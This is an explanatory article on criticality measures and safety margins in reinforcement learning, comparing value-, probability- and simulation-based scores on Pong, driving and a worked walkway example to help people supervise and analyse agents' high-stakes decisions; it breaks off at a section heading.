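# Safety margins and criticality measures for explaining the long-term consequences of decisions by AI agents

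## Sequential decisions and what is at stake in each of them

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions to achieve some result. It may move a paddle in a video game, steer a car or run commands on a computer. A criticality measure is a number that estimates how much the agent's long-term result depends on what it does at a given moment. A safety margin is a related measure of how many mistakes the agent can make, or how far it can drift towards failure, before the loss exceeds a stated limit. Both come from explainable reinforcement learning, in which researchers try to help people understand the behaviour of agents that learned by trial and error. They developed most of these measures before 2025, on small game-playing and driving agents.

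The video game Pong is a common example. Two paddles knock a ball back and forth across a screen, and on every frame the agent moves its paddle up or down. It receives +1 when the ball gets past the opponent, −1 when it misses the ball, and 0 otherwise. As Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) point out in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, it may not matter which way the paddle moves while the ball is far away, because the agent has plenty of time to undo a wrong move. When the ball is very close, one wrong move can lose the point.

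The time at which the score changes is a poor guide to which frame decided the point. After a good hit, the ball may take twenty frames to get past the opponent. The agent receives its +1 at the end of those frames, but nothing it does during them affects the point. Similarly, once the ball is nearly at the agent's line and the paddle is at the far end of the screen, moving up or down makes no difference, because the agent made the choice that lost the point some frames earlier.

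Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, asked 72 people recruited online about six Pong positions. The participants agreed that a particular action was essential in only two of them, both with the ball about to reach the paddle. The paper argues that in many tasks, the agent's immediate action has little effect on the outcome in most states, and that a few "critical states" are the exception. Limiting the claim to "many tasks" is about right, because a robot on a tightrope, for example, is in a critical state most of the time. The claim also concerns only one action at a time. A paddle that moves the wrong way for one frame can recover, but it may not after thirty.

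### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act and scoring what happens. The terms below follow the standard usage in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025).

A state, $s$, is the situation at one moment, including everything that affects what can happen next. A single image from Pong is not quite a full state, because it does not show which way the ball is moving. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) therefore used several consecutive frames as one state for its game-playing agents. An action, $a$, is one of the things the agent can do in a state, such as moving the paddle up. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. Some policies always pick the same action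 in the same state. An episode is one run of the task from start to end, which in Pong is one game to 21 points.

After each action, the agent receives a reward, $r_t$, a single number for step $t$. The designer's goals enter the mathematics only through this number, so every quantity calculated from it reflects what the designer included or left out. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, trained three agents to drive on the same simulated highway. They penalised collisions equally for all three but varied the rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-most lane. In identical traffic, a chance to move into the right-most lane can greatly affect the return of one such agent and hardly affect another's.

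The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, with later ones usually counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weight of a reward falls with delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point received twenty steps from now counts as 0.82 points, and one received two hundred steps from now counts as 0.13. The discount factor is the first setting to check when using these measures to look for long-term consequences, because heavy discounting makes a mistake with late effects look minor.

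Two kinds of expected return do most of the work from here on. The state value, $V^\pi(s)$, is the return to expect from state $s$ if the agent simply follows its policy.

The action value, or Q-value, is the return to expect if the agent takes a particular action now, whether or not its policy would have chosen it, and follows the policy afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

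The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the randomness in the environment and the policy. The value of a state is the average of its action values, each weighted by how often the policy picks that action in that state. A person can calculate these values exactly for a tiny task, but in a game like Pong the agent has only a neural network's estimates, which can be wrong.

### Three questions about an action

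When a self-driving car brakes, a passenger may ask what in the input led it to brake, such as a pedestrian at the kerb or only a shadow. Feature importance methods address this question. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output. The passenger may instead ask what would have happened if the car had kept going, or how serious the consequences of a mistake at that moment would have been.

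Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers and sorted explanations of single actions mainly into those that score input features and those that describe expected outcomes. The second kind was less common, with 31 papers. The scheme has no separate category for explanations of how serious a mistake would be. It includes critical states, but as a means of summarising a whole policy.

Amitai and colleagues divide explanations slightly differently, into those that show what an agent attends to, those that answer "why?" and those that answer "what if?". They answer "why?" with reward decomposition, which splits an action's value into parts, such as the part due to speed and the part due to collisions. Saulières classes this technique under expected outcomes. That seems right, since reward decomposition, like a "what if?" display, compares what two actions lead to, although it gives amounts of reward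 and the display shows the scene itself.

A person can know what would have followed from another action without knowing how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a car is in the middle lane with another car alongside on its left. Holding speed is best, easing off slightly is nearly as good, and turning left causes a crash. The system that Amitai and colleagues built normally shows the agent's second-best action, which they consider the likeliest alternative and often the most informative one for non-experts. Here it would show the car easing off, and the viewer would see two uneventful drives. A supervisor who worries about crashes needs to know about the left turn. A number for how bad a mistake would be allows someone to rank ten thousand moments, which nobody could do by watching ten thousand pairs of clips, but it does not show what would go wrong.

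How much harm a mistake would do also depends on what counts as a mistake. It could be the worst available action or a typical one, and it could be a single action or several in a row. Grushin and colleagues, for example, define true criticality as the expected loss when random actions replace the agent's next few choices. Much of the disagreement between criticality measures comes from differences in how they define a mistake.

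### Two uses for the cost of a mistake

One use of criticality scores is to review an episode that went badly. Grushin and colleagues mention a lost game of Pong and a shipment that arrived 20 hours late after a series of detours. The record of such an episode can run to thousands or even millions of steps, too many to read in full. If each step has a criticality score, the analyst can start with the few decisions that most influenced the result and apply slower explanatory methods to those.

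The other use is during operation, when a team watches over several drones or self-driving trucks and cannot give all of them full attention. With a live score for each vehicle, the team can look closely when a wrong action would have serious consequences and do other work the rest of the time. Huang and colleagues had a related purpose. A passenger who hears that a car has driven a million miles without an accident still does not know which situations it handles badly, so they proposed showing her beforehand what the car does in the situations its policy treats as critical. She could then decide whether to ride in it at all and, if so, when to take the wheel.

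These uses place different requirements on a measure. The analyst can leave a simulator running overnight, but the supervising team needs a value before the agent acts. Grushin and colleagues note that computing true criticality usually takes too much simulation for that. The consequences of errors also differ. A false alarm wastes some of the analyst's time. A false negative occurs when the measure rates a moment as unimportant although a mistake then would have serious consequences, and it directs the team's attention elsewhere when a vehicle needs it.

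### The walkway example

A task small enough to solve by hand makes it easier to compare the measures. A robot stands on a walkway, 1, 2 or 3 steps from an edge. It has two actions. Left moves it one step closer to the edge, and Right moves it one step away, except at distance 3, where a wall blocks the move and the robot stays in place. If the robot reaches distance 0, it falls and the episode ends. If it has not fallen after 20 steps, it earns 100. This is the only reward and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), so the return is always either 100 or 0. The robot's policy is to go Right every time.

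Strictly speaking, the state should also include the number of steps already taken, but the distance is enough because the values under this policy are the same at every step count.

From distance 1 the robot moves to 2, then to 3, stands against the wall for the remaining 18 steps and collects 100. From distance 2 it reaches the wall one step sooner, and from distance 3 it is already there. So

$$V^\pi(1) = V^\pi(2) = V^\pi(3) = 100$$

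A supervisor watching a display of state value would see it stay at 100 as the robot walked from the edge to the wall, but the three positions are not equally safe. At distance 1, a single Left makes the robot fall, and the return drops to 0. At distance 2, a single Left does not reduce the return, because the policy takes the robot straight back. It would take two in a row to make the robot fall, and at distance 3 it would take three.

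State value misses this because it averages over what the policy does, and this policy never goes Left. If the robot instead chose each step by tossing a fair coin, its chance of lasting 20 steps would be about 7% from distance 1, 12% from distance 2 and 15% from distance 3, so its state values would be roughly 7, 12 and 15. State value therefore reflects only the dangers that the policy itself runs into. It leaves out the slipping wheel or software fault that makes a good policy go wrong once. A low state value can also wrongly suggest that the current decision matters. When a Pong paddle can no longer reach the ball, the state value has already fallen, but no available action makes any difference.

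The distinction is also useful in training. Wang and colleagues built a network with two branches, one estimating the state value and the other the advantage of each action, which is its action value minus the state value. They did this because in many states it is unnecessary to estimate the value of every action. In Enduro, a racing game, going left or right matters only when a collision is imminent. When they mapped which pixels influenced each branch, the value branch responded to the road and the horizon, where new cars appear, and the advantage branch responded only when a car was immediately in front.

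They also tested the network on a small maze whose exact action values they could compute, and added extra actions that did nothing to the original five. With five actions, the two-branch network learned the values about as fast as an ordinary one. With ten and twenty, it did better, because what it learned about a state carried over to all the equivalent actions there. On the walkway, the advantage of Left is 0 at distances 2 and 3, and −100 at distance 1.

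## Criticality read from the agent's own values and action probabilities

The walkway robot's own action values are enough to single out the edge, and many criticality measures use this idea. They take the action values or action probabilities that an agent already calculates when choosing an action and reduce them to one score for the current state. The score takes almost no computation and is available before the agent acts. Grushin and colleagues call such a score proxy criticality because it stands in for a slower measurement that requires simulation.

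All of these are one-step measures. They consider a single departure from the policy, after which the agent goes straight back to it.

### Measures that use action values

An early version came from research on how one agent can teach another. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, had a trained agent watch a beginner play Pac-Man or drive an underpowered car up a hill. The teacher could suggest an action only a limited number of times, so it needed to know which moments were worth a suggestion. Its "importance" score was the gap between the best and the worst action value:

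$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

The teacher gave advice when this gap reached a threshold. Torrey and Taylor took the formula from Clouse, who had used it to approximate a learner's confidence. They calculated it from the teacher's fully learned action values instead of the beginner's, which they thought made it a better indicator of importance. In Pac-Man, where one move can lose the game, the gap peaked periodically. It also rose and fell in the car task, although no single move there wins or loses.

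*Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) still uses the formula, applying it as a weight on each action component when training agents that choose several components at once. The paper takes the gap between advantages instead of action values, which gives the same result because the state value is the same for every action and cancels in the subtraction.

Huang and colleagues compared the best action with the average one. By their value-based definition, a state is critical when

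$$\max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \bar{Q}^\pi(s) > t$$

where $\bar{Q}^\pi(s)$ is the plain average of the action values over all $|\mathcal{A}|$ available actions, and $t$ is a threshold. The left-hand side is the return that an agent should expect to lose if it picks its next action at random instead of picking the best. The formula needs a list of actions to average over. For a simulated car that could turn its wheel by any amount within a range, Huang and colleagues divided the range into 200 settings.

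A third option is the variance of the action values, which measures how widely they spread around their average. Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, derived it from the uncertainty in the return. Suppose the agent picks its next action at random, with equal chances, and follows its policy afterwards. The variance of its return then has two parts:

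$$\mathrm{Var}(G_t \mid s) = \mathrm{Var}_a\left[Q^\pi(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_a\left[\mathrm{Var}(G_t \mid s,a)\right]$$

The first part of the variance comes from the choice of action, and the second from everything that happens after it. Karino and colleagues kept only the first part. If every action leads to the same coin toss for a large prize, the return varies a great deal, but their measure correctly gives the state zero importance. They tested it in a 121-cell maze with a column of cliffs down the middle and one gap. After training, the variance was highest in the gap, where two of the four moves lead off a cliff. In the video game Breakout, a frame in which the paddle was sure to return the ball did not count as critical.

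Spielberg and Azaria (2019), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, tied criticality to the variance of the optimal action values, $Q^*$, the returns expected if the agent acts perfectly after its next action. In practice, a person rated each state from 0 to 1, either directly or by supplying a rule of thumb, and they did not calculate the variance. For example, in a game where the agent fires one bullet at a moving target, they rated every state before the shot 1 and every state after it 0.

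Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, left the optimal policy out of the definition because it is often unknown, and described criticality more loosely as the variability of the expected return across actions. They also noted a problem with plain variance. A car on an empty, straight road does not seem to be in a critical state, but one sharp turn of the wheel would put it into a wall. The variance is low because most actions there are harmless. If 2 of 200 wheel settings cause a crash with a return of −100 and the rest return 0, the variance is 99, compared with a maximum of 2,500 when half of them cause a crash. Best-minus-average is only 1, while best-minus-worst is 100.

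Their suggestion was to weight the variance by how likely the agent is to take each action. In its usual form, a policy-weighted variance is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left(Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)\right)^2$$

Weighting actions by their probability is counterproductive if the aim is to make the straight road count as critical. A careful driver almost never swerves, so the swerve gets almost no weight and the score falls further. The other example is a chance to shoot a three-pointer in basketball, which matters more to a professional than to a novice who will probably miss. This example needs no weighting, because the novice's action value for shooting is already lower.

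### Measures that use action probabilities

Some agents output only a probability for each action and no action values. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, needed a score for such agents because they wanted to make them lose. Their attack slightly altered the images that an agent received, and it had to do so rarely enough to escape notice. They chose the moments by the gap between the most and the least probable action:

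$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

Reading criticality from an agent's action preferences assumes that a well-trained agent strongly prefers one action only when the others would reduce its reward. In a Pong example, altering the agent's input image at step 84, when the ball was about to arrive, made it move down instead of up and miss. A similar alteration at step 25 had no effect on the score. Across five Atari games, altering images only when the agent strongly preferred one action reduced its rewards as much as altering them at every step, with about a quarter as many alterations.

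For agents that do estimate action values, Lin and colleagues first turned the values into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/T}}$$

The temperature, $T$, is a constant that the user picks. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the best action, and a high one makes the actions almost equally likely.

Huang and colleagues also gave a definition based on probabilities, using the entropy of the policy:

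$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Entropy is 0 when the agent always picks the same action and reaches its maximum, $\log |\mathcal{A}|$, when all actions are equally likely. A state is critical by this definition when the entropy is below a threshold.

### A case with twenty-one actions

These measures can disagree about which of two states is more critical. Grushin and colleagues give an example with 21 actions. In case A, the policy's action yields 100 and each of the other twenty yields −100. In case B, the yields range from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, and the policy picks the action that yields 100. The table adds the probability-based scores from a softmax with a temperature of 50.

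| Measure | Case A | Case B | More critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst action value | 200 | 200 | Tie |
| Best minus average action value | 190 | 100 | A |
| Variance of action values | 1,814 | 3,667 | B |
| Highest minus lowest probability ($T = 50$) | 0.72 | 0.18 | A |
| Entropy ($T = 50$; lower is more critical) | 1.38 | 2.53 | A |

Grushin and colleagues use this example to argue against variance, since ignoring the policy leads to a larger loss in A. They put the loss in A at 200, which counts only the twenty wrong actions. Their definition of a random action also includes the one the policy would have chosen, which lowers the expected loss to 190, but A still has the larger loss.

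The objection is stronger if case A is reversed, so that twenty actions yield 100 and only one yields −100. A random mistake is now almost always harmless, yet the variance is still 1,814 and best-minus-worst is still 200. Best-minus-average falls from 190 to about 10, which makes it the better measure for anyone concerned about random mistakes.

Best-minus-worst suits someone who expects the agent to take its worst action. The attack by Lin and colleagues tried to switch the agent from its most preferred action to its least preferred one, so the gap between those two mattered. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) used best-minus-worst to select clips of an agent's play, but they warned that it may not make sense when many actions are available, because the agent will never consider the worst one. That is a fair point about an agent that works properly, but it is less reassuring about one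 with a faulty sensor, which might take the worst action by mistake.

Best-minus-average has its own weakness because it depends on how the designer lists the actions. If the walkway robot had two buttons that both meant Right, its score at the edge would drop from 50 to 33 without the edge becoming any safer. The softmax scores similarly depend on the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the probability gap is almost exactly 1 in both cases, and at 1,000 it is about 0.01 in both.

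### One step on the walkway

On the walkway, best-minus-worst is 100 at distance 1, where Left is worth 0 and Right is worth 100. It is 0 at distances 2 and 3, where both actions are worth 100. For distances 1, 2 and 3, best-minus-average is 50, 0 and 0, and the variance is 2,500, 0 and 0. Optimal action values would give the same results, because always going Right is already an optimal policy. All three measures are highest at the edge, but they are the same at distance 2, where two wrong moves are fatal, as at distance 3, where it takes three.

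The probability-based scores do worse. This robot always goes Right, so its probability gap is 1 and its entropy is 0 in every position, and by both scores its criticality is the same against the wall as at the edge. The policy-weighted variance is also 0 everywhere, because the policy gives Left zero probability.

The zeros at distances 2 and 3 depend on the assumption that the robot recovers perfectly after a slip. If it instead tosses a fair coin at every step, its best-minus-worst gaps with all 20 steps left are about 13, 9 and 3. These gaps separate the three positions because a robot that has just stepped the wrong way may well do it again. But the gap at the edge has fallen from 100 to 13, because the coin-tossing robot will probably fall whatever it does next. A low score can therefore mean either that the state is safe or that the policy is too poor for one good action to help much.

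*Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) discusses the same assumption in the context of advice. A teacher's action values are correct only if the student then follows the teacher's policy, but students usually go back to their own. In the paper's example, a person plays Pac-Man for short-term survival, and a far-sighted agent may recommend a move that helps only as part of a longer plan, which the person will not carry out. The problem also arises when a human takes over from an agent at a critical moment, because the agent's score is based on the assumption that the agent will keep acting.

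### Errors in the agent's estimates

The walkway values are exact, but a trained agent has only estimates, and errors in those estimates carry over into the score. Suppose the robot had practised only at distances 2 and 3, and its network gave similar estimates at distance 1. It would estimate a return of 100 for both actions at the edge, and every value-based measure would be 0. This is the most serious objection to using these measures for supervision, because they give false negatives for dangers the agent has not learned about, which is where it needs help.

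Amir and Amir warn that low-quality agents may not recognise states that people would consider important. Grushin and colleagues considered defining criticality by the action that the policy rates worst, but rejected this partly because that action might not actually be bad. The score would then understate how bad a mistake could be.

Recent evidence suggests that value estimates are rough but still useful. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) tests a critic, a network that estimates how promising a state is, on pairs of actions from randomly chosen states. The task was run onwards three times from each action to see which did better. Among the 195 pairs with different results, the critic ranked the better action first 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of its apparent errors probably come from the reference results, since each action had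 only three runs. The critic also gave similar values to both actions in most pairs, with a median gap of 0.008. The agent completed 70.4% of its tasks when it used the critic at every step to choose among up to four candidate actions, trying each for one step in a copy of the environment. It completed 56.9% when it chose by majority vote.

The paper also notes that the ranking's reliability depends on the size of the gap. For criticality, this means a large gap is more trustworthy than a small one. A gap near zero may reflect a real tie or a danger that the critic has missed.

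Karino and colleagues got useful results even from values the agent was still learning. In the cliff maze, they had the agent take its best-known action 95% of the time in the states with the highest variance and explore more elsewhere. The median number of steps needed to learn the shortest path fell from 22,815 to 6,450. They left the remaining 5% for exploration because the estimates could still be wrong.

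For some purposes, the user wants to see the agent's errors. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a passenger who sees that a car's policy does not treat stopping at a red light as critical has a good reason not to ride in it. A supervisor who relies on the score for warnings does not benefit from such errors and needs another source to check it against. Amir and Amir suggest combining the scores of several agents. The human ratings that Spielberg and Azaria used are also independent of the agent's estimates, but rating states throughout a long training run takes a lot of work, so they proposed training a model on a sample of ratings.

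### When entropy is informative

Low entropy indicates a critical state only if the agent spreads its choices in the states that do not matter. Ordinary training gives it no reason to. Like the walkway robot, it can settle on one action everywhere, even where all the actions are equally good, and then every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used maximum-entropy training, which pays the agent a bonus for acting randomly:

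$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right)\right]$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. An agent trained this way acts less randomly only where randomness would lose it more reward than the bonus adds.

Even with this training, Huang and colleagues found action values more reliable. They mention action clipping as one way a policy can learn to collect the bonus without behaving randomly. If a car's steering command must lie between −1 and 1, the software may treat every larger number as 1. A policy that outputs random numbers above 1 then has high entropy but always turns the wheel fully to the same side. The entropy rule would not flag that state as critical even if the turn were essential.

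High entropy can also occur because an agent has never met a situation and has not learned which action to take, so it spreads its probability evenly. In a familiar situation, the same spread would mean that any action is fine. The reasoning behind the probability gap therefore assumes a well-trained agent. *CARL* (2025) reports the opposite of Huang's rule in a language-model agent, with higher entropy in the more critical states.

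Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, tried to combine values with entropy. They call the gap between the best and worst action values the classic measure, but object that it ignores how strongly the agent prefers one action. They argue that a state with several good actions is less critical than one with a single good action. One of their modified scores multiplies the gap by the agent's confidence, $1 - \mathcal{H}/\log|\mathcal{A}|$. The argument holds for random mistakes, but the correction can be too strong. For example, a car that must swerve round an obstacle may be equally willing to go left or right. With three actions available, its confidence is 0.37, so the score loses nearly two thirds of its value, although driving straight on is no less deadly.

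One comparison of the scores used runs of a simulated lunar lander from throughout its training. Each score was averaged over the steps of a run. The five runs ranked highest by best-minus-worst had an average reward of 117, and all lasted the full 1,000 steps without a landing. The confidence version's top five had a slightly higher average reward of 121. The version that did best multiplied the gap by a measure of closeness to the goal, based on state value. Its top five averaged a reward of 207 and took 319 steps. However, the test measured how well each score found good runs, and a run with many high-stakes moments need not be good. Multiplying by state value also lowers the score when the agent is doing badly, which is often when a supervisor should be watching.

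### Units and thresholds

Grushin and colleagues also object that the probability gap does not indicate how severe the consequences of a mistake would be. Whether falling off the walkway lost the robot 1 point or 1,000 points, it would go Right every time, and its probability gap would be 1. A gap between action values is at least in units of reward, so a user who knows what 100 points represent can interpret it.

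For agents that output probabilities, Grushin and colleagues used the gap between the logarithms of the highest and lowest probabilities. If the policy has the softmax form, some algebra shows what this gap contains:

$$\log \pi(a_{\text{best}} \mid s) - \log \pi(a_{\text{worst}} \mid s) = \frac{Q(s,a_{\text{best}}) - Q(s,a_{\text{worst}})}{T}$$

The gap is then best-minus-worst divided by the temperature, which equals 4 in both of the 21-action cases at a temperature of 50. Someone who knows the temperature can convert the gap back into reward, but this is unreliable in practice because trained networks follow the softmax form only approximately, if at all.

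A user can avoid units by flagging a fixed share of states. Karino and colleagues counted the top 10% of states as critical, and Huang and colleagues drew their driving examples from the same share. This works for an analyst who wants a shortlist, but it is a poor basis for an alarm because it flags about as many moments in a harmless task as in a dangerous one.

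## Criticality measured by simulating random actions

A score based on an agent's own estimates needs to be checked independently. Researchers usually did this by forcing the agent to take random or harmful actions at the highest-scoring moments and measuring how much reward it lost. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* that this test can miss false negatives because it leaves out low-scoring moments. They proposed simulating mistakes at individual moments regardless of score, and called the measured loss true criticality. The 2023 paper describes the idea in two pages, and their longer 2024 paper, revised in 2025, develops it.

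Suppose the agent has reached step $t$. It could follow its policy from there to the end. Or it could take $n$ random actions in a row, with every available action equally likely each time, and only then go back to its policy. True criticality is the difference between the two expected returns:

$$c(t,n) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[G_t\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}\left[G_t\right]$$

Here $\pi'(t,n)$ is the policy with random actions at steps $t$ to $t+n-1$. The user chooses $n$. Criticality is in units of reward, so a value of 50 for $n=1$ means that one random action would reduce the reward by 50 points on average.

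### From one random action to several

With a single random action, the definition comes close to a score that needs no simulation. If the policy is deterministic, its expected return is the value of the action it chooses, $Q^\pi(s,\pi(s))$. The expected return after one random action is the plain average of the action values, $\bar{Q}^\pi(s)$. So

$$c(t,1) = Q^\pi(s_t,\pi(s_t)) - \bar{Q}^\pi(s_t)$$

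The value-based score of Huang and colleagues subtracts the same average from the highest action value. The two are therefore equal whenever the agent takes its highest-valued action. Otherwise their score is larger, by the amount that the agent loses through its own choice:

$$\max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \bar{Q}^\pi(s) = c(t,1) + \left[\max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,\pi(s))\right]$$

In practice, Huang and colleagues calculate their score from a network's estimates, so the score is only an estimate of $c(t,1)$ even when the bracketed term is zero.

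For several random actions, the loss breaks down into one-step losses. Adding and subtracting the state value at each step along the way gives

$$c(t,n) = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi(s_{t+k}) - \bar{Q}^\pi(s_{t+k})\right]$$

where the average runs over the states that the random actions lead to, and steps after the end of the episode count as zero. This is a case of the performance difference lemma, a standard result that Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, use to argue that a robot learning from demonstrations should concentrate on critical moments. In words, the criticality of a state for $n$ random actions is its own one-step criticality plus the discounted one-step criticality of wherever the random actions take the agent next.

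On the walkway, the policy of always going Right earns 100 from every position, so the criticality is 100 times the chance that the robot falls during the random actions:

| Random actions in a row | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 18.75 |
| 5 | 68.75 | 40.6 | 28.1 |

At distance 2, one random action cannot make the robot fall. Two random actions make it fall only if both are Left, which happens a quarter of the time, so the two-step criticality is 25. The sum above gives the same value, because the one-step criticality at distance 2 is 0 and the robot then has a half chance of being at distance 1, where the one-step criticality is 50. At distance 1, a second random action adds nothing, because a robot that survived the first is at distance 2.

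The one-step measures gave distances 2 and 3 the same score, but two random actions are enough to separate them. A larger $n$ is not always better. If all 20 actions are random, the three criticalities are about 93, 88 and 85, so the robot's position hardly affects them.

Simulating several random actions in a row can also give a noticeable criticality score to Spielberg and Azaria's empty, straight road, even though each separate action is nearly always safe. One random turn of the wheel there loses only 1 point on average. If 2 of the 200 wheel settings remain dangerous at every step, 32 random turns in a row lose about 27 points on average, ignoring discounting.

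### Running the simulation

To estimate the criticality of a moment, a program saves the simulator's state at that moment. It lets the policy continue and records the total discounted reward. It then reloads the saved state, takes $n$ random actions, returns control to the policy and records the total again. The difference between the two totals is one sample of the loss. The program repeats the random run many times, with new actions each time, and averages the differences.

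Each run has to stop somewhere. Grushin and colleagues stop after $h$ steps, counted from the saved moment and chosen so that everything later carries only a small share, $\epsilon$, of the total discount weight. That share is $\gamma^h$, which gives

$$h = \left\lceil \frac{\log \epsilon}{\log \gamma} \right\rceil$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a share of 1%, the horizon is 459 steps. With a factor of 0.999, it is 4,603 steps. Without discounting, the rule gives no finite horizon, so each run has to continue to the end of the episode. The 1% is a share of the discount weight and is a poor guide to the error in any particular measurement. If a random action does no harm for 500 steps and then makes the agent lose the game, a simulation of 459 steps records no loss.

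The number of random runs depends on how much their results vary. After each run, the program calculates

$$\frac{t_\alpha\,\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $\hat{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the $N$ losses so far and $t_\alpha$ is a constant from Student's t-distribution, close to 2 for large samples. Grushin and colleagues required at least ten runs and stopped when this quantity was no more than 0.2, at 95% confidence. If the losses have a standard deviation of 1, that takes about 100 runs, and if it is 2, nearly 400. The 0.2 is in points of reward, so it suits some tasks and not others. For one random action at the edge of the walkway, the standard deviation is 50, and the rule would ask for about 240,000 runs. Accepting an error of 5 points brings this below 400.

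The rule also has a statistical flaw. *Finite-sample performance of absolute precision stopping rules* (Singham and Schruben, 2012) shows that a basic rule of this kind gives the wrong confidence level even when all its assumptions hold. A simulation may stop because its first few results happen to agree. At distance 3 on the walkway, three random actions make the robot fall one time in eight, so there is a 26% chance that the first ten runs contain no fall. The standard deviation is then 0, so the program stops and reports a criticality of 0 when the true figure is 12.5. This is a false negative, the kind of error that researchers would use this measurement to find. The rule is most likely to miss rare disasters, and the simplest remedy is to raise the minimum number of runs. With at least 35 runs, the chance of seeing no fall drops below 1%.

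Measuring criticality this way is slow. Grushin and colleagues measured it at each moment for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. With ten runs of 459 steps for each of these six numbers, a single moment required 27,540 simulated steps. They measured 1,000 moments per agent, with two agents in each of two Atari games, which took about a week on a desktop computer with an eight-core processor and one graphics card. During operation, they therefore use a proxy score that is quick to compute and look it up in a table prepared from these measurements.

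### Separating the action from luck

The program runs the unaltered policy only once, which is enough if the same actions always have the same result. It also relies on being able to save and reload the simulator's state, since otherwise every run would have to replay the episode from the start.

Atari games meet both conditions in their original form. However, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, a guide to the standard software for these games, the current versions repeat the agent's previous action instead of its new one 25% of the time. This is meant to stop agents from succeeding by memorising a sequence of moves. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* strongly encourages researchers to leave this setting on.

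With the setting on, the single run of the unaltered policy could go unusually well or badly, which would shift every difference by the same amount. The stopping rule is based on how much the differences vary, so it cannot detect an error they all share. The same problem arises when the policy itself is partly random. In the Atari experiments, one of the two training methods, APE-X, produced agents whose action values changed slightly each time they received the same image. Grushin and colleagues still ran the unaltered policy only once, reasoning that the games were deterministic, but this does not rule out randomness in the policy. Averaging several unaltered runs would have been safer and would have added little computation compared with the random runs.

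Another remedy is to give both runs the same random numbers. If a gust of wind hits a drone in both runs, its effect largely cancels in the subtraction, and most of the remaining difference is due to the action. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea where there is no simulator to reload. It uses a learned model to predict how a recorded episode would have gone with a different action under the same randomness. The paper uses the predicted returns in training to separate the effect of an action from luck, and proves conditions under which this reduces the variance of the training signal without biasing it. Such a model was easier to learn than an ordinary one in settings where the surroundings were harder to predict than the effects of the agent's actions. It could in principle estimate criticality for a real vehicle, which can't be rewound, but the model's errors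 would affect the estimate.

### Definitions that Grushin and colleagues rejected

A criticality measure could instead compare the random actions with an optimal policy, so that it depended only on the situation and not on the agent. Grushin and colleagues rejected this as impractical, because nobody has an optimal policy for most tasks, and finding one can be intractable. Another reason to keep the agent's own policy, at least for the part after the random actions, is that a supervisor needs to know how the actual agent would recover. A perfect driver might recover from a skid that the agent would turn into a crash.

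They also decided against replacing the agent's best action with its worst, partly because the agent may misjudge which action is worst. On the walkway, the worst sequence is Left every time, which reduces the reward by 100 once $n$ equals the distance from the edge. This loss is easier to interpret than a figure like 12.5. But the policy's action values can't be used to identify this sequence, even when they are exactly right. At distance 3, Left and Right both have a value of 100, so neither is worse. If the program breaks the tie by choosing Right, the robot never falls, however many actions the program replaces. Finding the worst sequence takes a search or, for larger tasks, a second agent trained to cause failures, while uniform random actions require neither.

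They also considered variance as a measure of criticality, but argued against it using the case with 21 actions. Variance is also misleading on the walkway, because once a fall is more likely than not, the variance of the return decreases as the danger grows. At distance 1, for example, going from one random action to five raises the chance of a fall from 50% to 69% but lowers the variance from 2,500 to 2,148.

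The last alternative was to leave out discounting. This would let a user read criticality as points lost in the game, but Grushin and colleagues considered it unfair to the agent, which had learned to maximise discounted reward. Their objection is reasonable if the aim is to judge how well the agent does what it learned to do, but less convincing if the aim is to find decisions with serious long-term consequences, because discounting makes late losses look small. An analyst can record both the discounted and undiscounted totals from the same runs if each run continues to the end of the episode.

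### What a random action stands for

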